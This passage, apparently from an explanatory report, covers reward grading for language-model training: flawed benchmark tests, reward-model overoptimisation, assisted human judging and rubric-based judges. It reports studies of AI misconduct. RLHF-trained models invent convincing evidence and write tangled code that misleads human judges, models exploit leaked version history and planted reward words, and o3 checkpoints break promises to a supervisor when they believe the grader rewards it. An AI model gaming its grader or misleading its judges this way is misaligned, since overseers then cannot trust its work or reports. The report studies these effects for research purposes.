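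The filter also appears in programming. To build SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug-fixing tasks that it abandoned in 2026, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and 82 of them (59.4%) had serious flaws. That puts the rate for the whole benchmark at 16% or more. If the other 362 tasks have no serious flaws, the rate among the tasks o3 found hard is more than three times the overall rate.

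In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. A policy trained on such a task would fail even when it fixed the bug properly, unless it guessed or remembered the missing detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them it drew on its memory of the software's release notes in its reasoning.

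### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

The grader's error rates, treated as fixed so far, can also rise during training because the policy learns what the grader accepts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with no instruction or reward designed to encourage deception.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem. They trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and once with one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programs, so they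 watched how people check code and found that people mostly wrote two or three simple tests. They therefore set the programming reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes and could see the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

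| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False positive rate, before and after | Overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate, yet people approved of them more. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The judges tried as hard with the trained models as with the untrained ones. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests.

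The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the judges had to rely on tests. Many of these programs passed all three to five tests that a judge wrote, even though training had not used those tests. The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test.

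To put these numbers into the formula above, suppose the judges never missed a correct program and the policy succeeded 10% of the time. Then 27% of the programs they approved would have been correct before training, and 19% afterwards.

These results may not generalise far, because the models had only about 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the time limits were tight. Only ten programmers took part, and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant. The programming reward was also deliberately weak, although it agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the judges agreed with one another. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model using the true answers, its accuracy improved and its remaining errors misled people far less often. The persuasion therefore came from rewarding what looks right rather than from reinforcement learning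 itself.

Developers can't easily spot the problem by reading samples, because they may also misjudge the work. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect deception from a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did no better than chance.

### Is the problem fundamental?

Casper and colleagues predicted much of this a year earlier. They sort the weaknesses of reinforcement learning from human feedback into *tractable* ones, which better practice could fix, and *fundamental* ones, which would require a different method. Mistakes from boredom, haste or pay per item are tractable, and so is the problem with the robotic hand, since a second camera would have helped.

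They regard two other weaknesses as fundamental. First, people judge difficult work badly even with complete information and plenty of time. In an experiment they cite by Saunders and colleagues, people checking summaries with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors. Second, models can mislead people. A reward model learns what people approve of, so the policy is rewarded for work that seems good, even if it isn't.

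Both points look right, but "fundamental" means less here than it sounds. Casper and colleagues call a weakness fundamental if fixing it would require a method other than reinforcement learning from human feedback. Having a person judge with substantial help from a model may already count as a different method, and they acknowledge that the boundary is blurry. Their argument shows that unaided human approval stops being a good reward at some level of difficulty, but whether the same is true of approval given with a model's help is an empirical question.

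Leike, who worked on the 2017 experiments with simulated robots, starts from this question in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Leike prefers to describe the problem as supervising hard tasks, though researchers often describe it as controlling a system smarter than its overseers. Someone has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a statement is true or whether an agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions, without a reliable record of the right answer. This framing makes the problem easier to study because people can supervise some tasks well and others badly, so researchers can show that a method works on the first kind before anyone trusts it on the second.

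Progress is difficult to measure when nobody knows the answers. Running a program settles some questions and a more expert judge can settle others, but eventually no better expert is available. Leike suggests tampering with a response of unknown quality by inserting a flaw, so that the altered version is almost certainly worse. A good method for judging responses should prefer the original. It is difficult, however, to make the inserted flaws resemble the mistakes that models actually make.

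### Helping people judge

The case for assistance relies on the generation-verification gap twice. Judging a program is easier than writing it, and judging a specific complaint about it, such as "line 40 fails on an empty list", is easier than judging the whole program.

The most recent successes are in finding bad answer keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December 1 study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that researchers had been using for years. The models' shared answer differed from the key on 69 of them. The key was wrong in 63 of those cases, and the models' answer was right in 61. But this method can't find errors that the models share with the key.

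Mathematicians working on FrontierMath, a benchmark whose typical problem takes a specialist several hours, had a similar experience. Other mathematicians had reviewed each problem, and when Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, arranged second reviews of a random sample, they found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third. The corrected version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. The counts may not all use the same definition of an error, but it seems clear that expert reviewers working alone had missed most of the errors.

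In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI compared AI-assisted and human review more directly on SWE-Bench Pro, the harder benchmark it had recommended to replace SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by reading the code and running tests, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinion before they looked at the filter's analysis. The assisted researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

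The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this problem more often than any other on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents and researcher found it in 4.1%. If the engineers were right, assistance was weakest at finding false positives, the errors that matter most when success is rare. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter.

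A corrected answer key or test then works for every rollout on its task, so developers can spend hours of expert and machine time getting it right. Help with judging individual rollouts has to be much faster, and the evidence for it is older and weaker. At OpenAI, Leike's team trained a model to write critiques of code. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and documented them, and the model was rewarded for helpful criticism. It missed far fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT did. Leike estimates that achieving the same improvement without this training would have taken about 30 times the pretraining compute.

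The critic did not clearly help people, though, when they had to tell correct programs from incorrect ones without running them. Judges did better on average with critiques, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and hoped that a stronger critic would give a clearer one. A critic that is excellent at finding planted bugs can still be of little use for finding the bugs a policy produces naturally.

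Another experiment from the same period changed the policy instead of the judge. The team trained one model to solve school mathematics problems correctly and convince a small checking model. They trained a second model to write wrong solutions that would convince the checker, and trained the checker to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Leike calls this *checkability training*. The team then gave the solutions to people, with 45 seconds for each. Over successive rounds of training, people judged the solutions more accurately and quickly, although they had taken no part in the training. When the team trained a model only to be correct, people became worse at judging its solutions.

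The policy trained to write clearer solutions solved fewer problems than it could have with ordinary training. Leike attributed this to making the model do all its thinking in the text that the checker read. He suggested letting it think privately first and then write a clear solution, but the team had not tried this by the time of the talk. The experiment also used problems that a child can solve, which are much easier than the tasks where people need this help.

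In a *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Wen and colleagues found that a single persuasive model can convince a judge of a falsehood. In a debate, the opposing model has a reason to expose the trick. One experiment that Wen and colleagues cite had an encouraging result, stated in its title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The method still requires a judge who can recognise a good objection and a question where the honest side can point to short, checkable evidence.

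The remaining proposal is to split a task into parts that people can check one at a time. Zhai and colleagues did a version of this by judging the wording, explanation and answer of each exam question separately. Among the questions that failed their first check, most had sound wording but only about half had sound answers, so the repairers knew where to look. Checking the parts separately didn't help much in engineering or the humanities, where they could not settle whether even the wording of most of those questions was valid.

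Splitting a solution into steps also does not always make judging more reliable. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and a checker passes a flawed step 5% of the time and fails a sound one 1% of the time. The checker would then pass 4% of solutions with a single flawed step and fail 18% of perfect solutions. If 0.1% of solutions are correct and the rest have one flawed step each, about 2% of the accepted solutions would be correct, as before. Splitting helps if each step is much easier to judge than the whole, or if wrong solutions tend to contain several flaws. However, training a policy against the checker favors wrong solutions with only one flaw, because they pass more often.

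Wen and colleagues say that researchers have seldom tested any of these aids on subtle, misleading errors. A critic or debate that helps people catch ordinary mistakes may help less against a policy that has learned over thousands of training steps which mistakes people overlook.

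## How much training can a small number of expert judgements support?

Some experts judge well but slowly. If an editor needs half an hour to assess a short story, a developer can perhaps collect a few thousand assessments, and a reward model must supply the millions of other rewards. This works until the policy has changed so much that the reward model's scores no longer predict the expert's judgements. Since 2022, researchers have been measuring when that happens, and recent results suggest that the same number of judgements is much more useful when they are spread over the training run than when they are all collected at the start.

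### Why a reward model wears out

A reward model trained on a few thousand judgements can score answers that nobody has judged, because answers have a lot in common. For example, a model can learn from comparisons of summaries how much readers mind omissions and invented facts, then look for these in new summaries. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, whatever the models' size. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the results, but repeating the same ones four times didn't.

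Random errors in a reward model's scores do limited harm, as do random errors in human grades. If the errors have the same spread as true quality, on average only half of the apparent improvement is real, but true quality still rises with the score.

Quality goes down when the policy starts to write answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If the longer answer happened to be better in every comparison, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after the extra text stops being useful. Gao and colleagues think this effect causes most of the decline they measured.

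### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting new human judgements at every stage would have cost too much. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against a small model's score and measured how the gold score changed.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy alone: it writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting policy, they used the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. It takes answers from the optimised policy and averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is than it was under the starting policy. With *d* for the square root of this divergence, the gain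 in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Each method has its own *a* and *b*, which also depend on the reward model. Roughly, *a* sets how fast the gain builds up and *b* how fast errors eat into it. Setting the slope to zero gives the position and height of each peak:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; d^* = \frac{a}{2b},\; R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b} \qquad\qquad \text{RL}:\; d^* = e^{a/b-1},\; R^* = b\,d^*$$

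With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25 for best-of-n, values chosen only to keep the sums easy, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2, a KL divergence of 4, with a gain of 1. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the peak corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. The gain falls to zero at *d* = 4, which would take about 24 million answers. For reinforcement learning with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4, with a gain of 1.36, and the gain falls to zero at a KL divergence of about 55. The small reward model's own score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score will miss the peak.

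The curves show averages over many questions, and results on single questions are less regular. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a rambling answer about tornadoes, which the gold model scored far lower. From 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than "A sponge".

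Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold score. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their settings. A policy five times larger had less to gain because it started with a higher score, but its score peaked at about the same KL divergence.

The gold model is correct by definition, so the curves leave out the additional errors that human judges make. The policies were also too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could.

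### More comparisons and more prompts

Over-optimisation can happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. A quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so this is weak evidence for the exact formula.

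Gao and colleagues could not say neatly how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best gain *M* comparisons can support at a KL divergence of *K* is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The logarithm comes from selecting the best of many answers. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Since *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, the gain they support grows just as slowly. Moving the policy much beyond a KL divergence of log *M* then brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation.

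Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √log *M* accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and log *M* for 99.0%, so the test barely distinguishes the two. Growth is very slow either way. From 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons, √log *M* increases by only a quarter, though the gain itself need not rise by the same proportion because the fitted curves also contain a constant. The pattern held when a third of the labels were randomly reversed.

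These experiments used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers, without training a policy. Aouad and colleagues also fixed all the comparisons in advance. Their law therefore provides little evidence about training in which a developer chooses new comparisons after seeing how the policy has changed.

Adding prompts while keeping the same grader helps even less. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) added 5 million prompts to an original 1 million and got no improvement. Test scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then fell. On about 90% of the new prompts, the grader rated the policy's answers above reference answers that were meant to be the best available. The researchers read the highly rated answers and found that many were worse than the references and contained phrasing patterns that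 inflated the score.

Training stayed useful for longer when the grader had a reliable way to check answers. Test scores rose throughout training on tasks with program verifiers, until about step 2,800 with a model that compared each answer with a known correct one, and until about step 2,100 with a reward model trained on preferences. Shen and colleagues then added only the lowest-scoring 10% of new prompts to the original set and trained on mathematics and coding first. Human ratings of their larger model rose from 64.4 to 67.6. On the smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts made results worse.

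### Going back to the expert

A developer can also stop near the peak, collect judgements on what the policy now writes, update the grader and continue training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a distance *d* into *k* rounds adds *b d* log *k* to the gold score, if *a* and *b* stay the same in every round and the rounds' distances add up to *d*. In the example above, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to 3.24 at the same total distance. Running every round to its own peak would multiply the gain by *k* without limit, so the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

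Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried the approach on two tasks without answer keys. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word short stories. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each. Stronger models served as the expert, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging the stories and Opus 4.5 judging the plans. They wrote a detailed critique of each piece and then scored it out of 100. The everyday grader started as a copy of the policy's model, so it was no more capable than the policy.

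Their training loop had four steps:

1. The expert critiques and scores a batch of the policy's work, and the grader learns from the results.
2. The policy trains against the grader's scores.
3. Training stops, either after a fixed number of steps or when a spot check by the expert shows that quality has started to fall.
4. The expert critiques a batch of the policy's latest work, the grader learns from that too, and training resumes.

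Ye and Benton taught the grader either by putting the expert's guidance into its prompt, as a rubric or worked examples, or by fine-tuning it to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. For comparison, they also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert samples and raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of this gain each method of teaching the grader recovered, and how many times fewer expert samples it needed.

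| Grader | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Given only the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Prompted with the expert's guidance | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, smaller batches | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, larger batches | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

For Haiku 4.5, prompting did no better than leaving the grader alone, and with rubrics almost all of the improvement came in the first round, unlike the steady gains in Gao and colleagues' formula. Choosing between prompts and checking for over-optimisation used most of the expert samples, so even finding out when to stop uses up scarce judgements. A panel of models can do some of this checking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) train a policy against one grader and evaluate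 it with three frontier judges from different model families. The panel saves expert time but may miss the same errors as the grader.

Fine-tuning worked much better, but it took more than one round. Ye and Benton retrained the story policy from scratch with graders from different rounds. On the early stories, all the graders agreed with the expert about equally well. Several hundred steps later, the first-round grader, which had been fine-tuned only on stories from the untrained policy, agreed with the expert less than the others did. Training with it did not produce the full gain, but training with the second- or third-round grader did.

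The savings still leave a lot of work. For stories, the ceiling took roughly 150,000 expert samples. Using 20 times fewer would leave about 7,500, and using 3 times fewer would leave about 50,000. At half an hour per critique, a human expert would need about two working years to critique 7,500 samples and about thirteen to critique 50,000.

### Why critiques beat scores

Ye and Benton also trained a grader on the expert's scores alone, with as many samples as in the largest story runs. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. A score of 62 marks a story as mediocre but doesn't show which of its many features mattered, whereas a critique can identify a clichéd ending or a plot hole. The scores were also noisy, since repeated gradings of the same story typically differed by 4 or 5 points.

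A grader that learned only from the expert's critiques did as well as one that learned from both critiques and scores. This is useful because experts may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to decide between a score of 62 and 65. The grader that learned only from scores did worse, but some of the difference may arise because it produced a number directly, while the other two wrote out an assessment first.

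A model is also a convenient expert because its standards for a good story don't shift with fatigue or over the course of a project, and Opus can supply the 100,000 judgements that the comparison needs. In the planning task, the expert and the grader both came from Anthropic, which may have made the expert easier to imitate. Opus's score also defined success, so recovering 100% of the gain means meeting Opus's standards, including their weaknesses. Direct training on its scores eventually made the outputs too alike, and the researchers had to choose a cut-off by hand. The multiples in the table are rough because they come from two tasks, with one or two runs per method. Because the method gets more training out of each slow expert judgement, it would also spread the effects of an expert's mistakes.

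### Choosing what to ask

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that needs fewer judgements because it chooses which answers to ask about. The system updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model then predict which answer in each pair a person would prefer, and the system asks about the pair on which their predictions vary most. For example, if the task is to classify the sentiment of a comment, the system would learn almost nothing from a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", because both give the same classification, but it could learn from a choice between "positive" and "Neutral".

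Asghari and colleagues trained a policy with 9 billion parameters on fewer than 20,000 comparisons, and it did as well as one trained in the standard way on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance. They project that a million comparisons would match a billion with the standard method, but this extends the standard method's curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data they tested. They measured the tenfold saving, but here too all the comparisons came from a model instead of people. That reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, also judged the final results.

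Ye and Benton tried something similar and saw no benefit. Critiques of the pieces on which the grader was least certain, or disagreed most with the expert, improved their prompted graders no more than critiques of random pieces. The results may differ because a prompt has room for only five to ten full critiques, while a reward model can learn from thousands of carefully chosen comparisons.

### When the policy learns about the grader

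Models can also learn a judge's taste efficiently. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write instructions for generating poems that would please a judge with a hidden rubric. In one run with a budget of 1,000 scored poems, Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 91% of the gap between instructions written blind and instructions written with the rubric in view. Working out what the judge wanted was the assigned task in this study, but in ordinary training it is a shortcut around the intended task.

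Sometimes the shortcut is specific to one environment. At the coding company Poolside, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend during training, to about 64%. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, traced the jump to version history left in the test environments. This reward hacking was easy to fix.

*Reward-seeking* is a broader tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, explain why reward hacking and reward-seeking don't imply each other. A model that has learned to mark difficult tests "skip" is hacking its reward, perhaps without representing the grader at all. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as it believes good behaviour is rewarded, which makes it hard to tell from a model that does what its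 developers want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two by changing what models believe about the grader. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers tested checkpoints from o3's capabilities training at OpenAI, before any safety training.

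| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The checkpoints also sided increasingly with the grader against users and leadership on trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Training on reward hacking had a similar effect in the open model gpt-oss-120b, where it increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The o3 results come from a single run. They show the effect of more reinforcement learning, but the researchers did not vary task difficulty.

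Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) does vary difficulty, but on a much smaller scale. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote short texts under requirements such as "no commas", and the grader secretly gave extra reward for the word "silver". The experimenters varied how hard it was to earn the legitimate part of the reward.

| Legitimate reward | Its value during training | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
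|---|---|---|
| Only for meeting every requirement | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| For the easiest requirement alone | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| For meeting any one requirement | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the task was too hard for the model and slowest when the model could still improve at it. GRPO's advantage formula may explain this. Suppose a grader gives 0.9 for solving a task and 0.1 for including an irrelevant word, and all eight rollouts fail the task but one contains the word. That rollout's advantage is +2.65, the same as a lone correct solution would get, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A small flaw in the grader can therefore affect the update as much as a correct solution would whenever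 nothing else distinguishes the rollouts, which is usually the case on tasks the policy almost never solves.

Making the hack rare or forbidden gave little protection. In a separate test with stories about a forest, the model initially used the word "Tuesday" in 0.16% of its texts, but in 48% after 100 steps of training with a reward for it. Banning words with the letter "v", including "silver", made "silver" spread faster, apparently because the ban made the legitimate reward harder to earn.

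Shen and colleagues found less hacking on prompts with low scores, which seems to suggest the opposite. But a low score meant only that the policy's answer failed to beat a good reference, so many of those prompts may have been moderately hard rather than hopeless. Models also differ in how readily they learn to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, on which reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a hack over from one problem to the next. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's gpt-oss models carried hacks over much more readily.

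## Can a stronger model do the grading, and what if none is stronger?

In Ye and Benton's story experiment, a much stronger model stood in for the human expert. Developers who train small models often use a larger one in the same way. A developer training the most capable model in the world can't, so it has to use a grader that is about as good as the policy, or worse. Whether such a grader is good enough depends largely on how much easier it is to judge a task than to do it.

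### Labels and marks from a model

Model feedback began as a replacement for the contractors who compared pairs of responses. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people still write a list of principles, but a model decides which of two responses follows them better. A reward model trained on these decisions then scores rollouts in the usual way. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a shift from reinforcement learning from human feedback to reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

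A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose language model that grades responses in place of a reward model. The developer gives it the task, the response and instructions, and asks for a mark, often from 1 to 10. People write only the instructions, so the judge's standard for a 7 comes from its own training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical conversations. They tested the trained model on 1,000 other conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark whose marking criteria physicians wrote. The model scored 23.9% after training on the judge's marks alone, and 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer.

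### Scoring a rubric item by item

Gunjal and colleagues got better results by giving the judge a rubric for each question. A stronger model reads the reference answer, writes 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one Essential (weight 1.0), Important (0.7), Optional (0.3) or Pitfall (0.9). The judge marks each criterion yes or no, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. A response meets a Pitfall criterion by avoiding the mistake it describes.

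One question in their data asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly can do harm. One hypothetical response calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Another recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

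| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with calculation | Partial dose, without calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the correction is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq before noting the adjusted dose | 0.7 | Unclear | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
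| Says that the blood values indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Reward | 5.3 in total | 0.38 or 0.51 | 0.49 |

The full-dose response shows the steps but never gives an adjusted dose. A strict judge would fail it on that criterion, for a reward of 2.0/5.3, or 0.38. A lenient judge would pass it, for 2.7/5.3, or 0.51, more than the safer response gets. How the judge reads one loosely worded criterion therefore determines which response training makes more likely. Gunjal and colleagues also found fixed weights brittle. Their policies did best overall when the judge read the whole rubric, weighed the criteria itself, and gave a single mark from 1 to 10.

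Grading with a rubric is cheap once the criteria exist. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on about 320 prompts, each with around seven expert-curated criteria. The run had 50 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 12,800 rollouts. Using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge cost about $12, or roughly a tenth of a cent per rollout.

### Who should write the criteria?

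Since the marking costs so little, most of the remaining human work is in the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues compared several sources of criteria on the same HealthBench test:

| Reward during training | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

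A model given a reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the human ones, but its rubrics were worse without the answer. A developer can apparently have experts write answers instead of criteria, but still needs one or the other for each task. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test, so some of the gains may be specific to that judge. Policies trained on science rubrics also did up to 7% better, in relative terms, on a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, so the choice of judge doesn't explain all of the gains.

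In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for human criteria. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses in which the worse one was often longer, better formatted or more confident, or the reasoning contained hidden errors. Judges picked the better response with no rubric, with their own rubric, or with one written by human experts. Both the judges and the experts saw only the instruction when they wrote their rubrics.

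| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, and some judges did worse because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that would mislead them. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the judges do on ordinary pairs, but the gap between the last two columns shows the effect of the rubric, since nothing else changed. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate, but the model's rubric rewards correct arithmetic, so the judge using it preferred a response that assumed 3%.

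More computing didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when it used 32 sampled rubrics instead of 4. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two human criteria per task, against 58.0% with its own full rubric. The models had trouble working out which requirements matter when the instruction doesn't state them. A reference answer reveals many of those requirements, which probably explains why model-written rubrics did so well for Gunjal and colleagues.

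Model-written criteria also tend to be too lenient. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, used 200 training examples to compare rubrics from three leading models with a human-revised version. The scores followed similar patterns, but the revised rubric was generally stricter. Lenient criteria do the most harm on hard tasks, where false positives can easily outnumber correct rollouts.

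People may not have to write criteria for every task, though. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on HealthBench with 13 general criteria and improved its score by 14.6%. Training with a separate rubric for each conversation improved it by 13.5%. Gunjal and colleagues had found that a generic list did poorly. The results may differ because Motwani and colleagues condensed their criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, which drew on physicians' work on thousands of conversations.

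### How often do judges agree with people?

A good rubric still needs a judge that applies it correctly. In *RubricBench*, judges given human rubrics were still wrong in at least about 15% of cases. Some identified in their reasoning that a response broke an essential requirement, then chose it anyway because its explanation was clearer. *QUBRIC* (2026) compares judges with people on 100 individual rubric decisions. The judges agreed with people on 75% to 86% of them, with Claude Sonnet 4 agreeing most often. With so few decisions, the true rates could easily be several points higher or lower.

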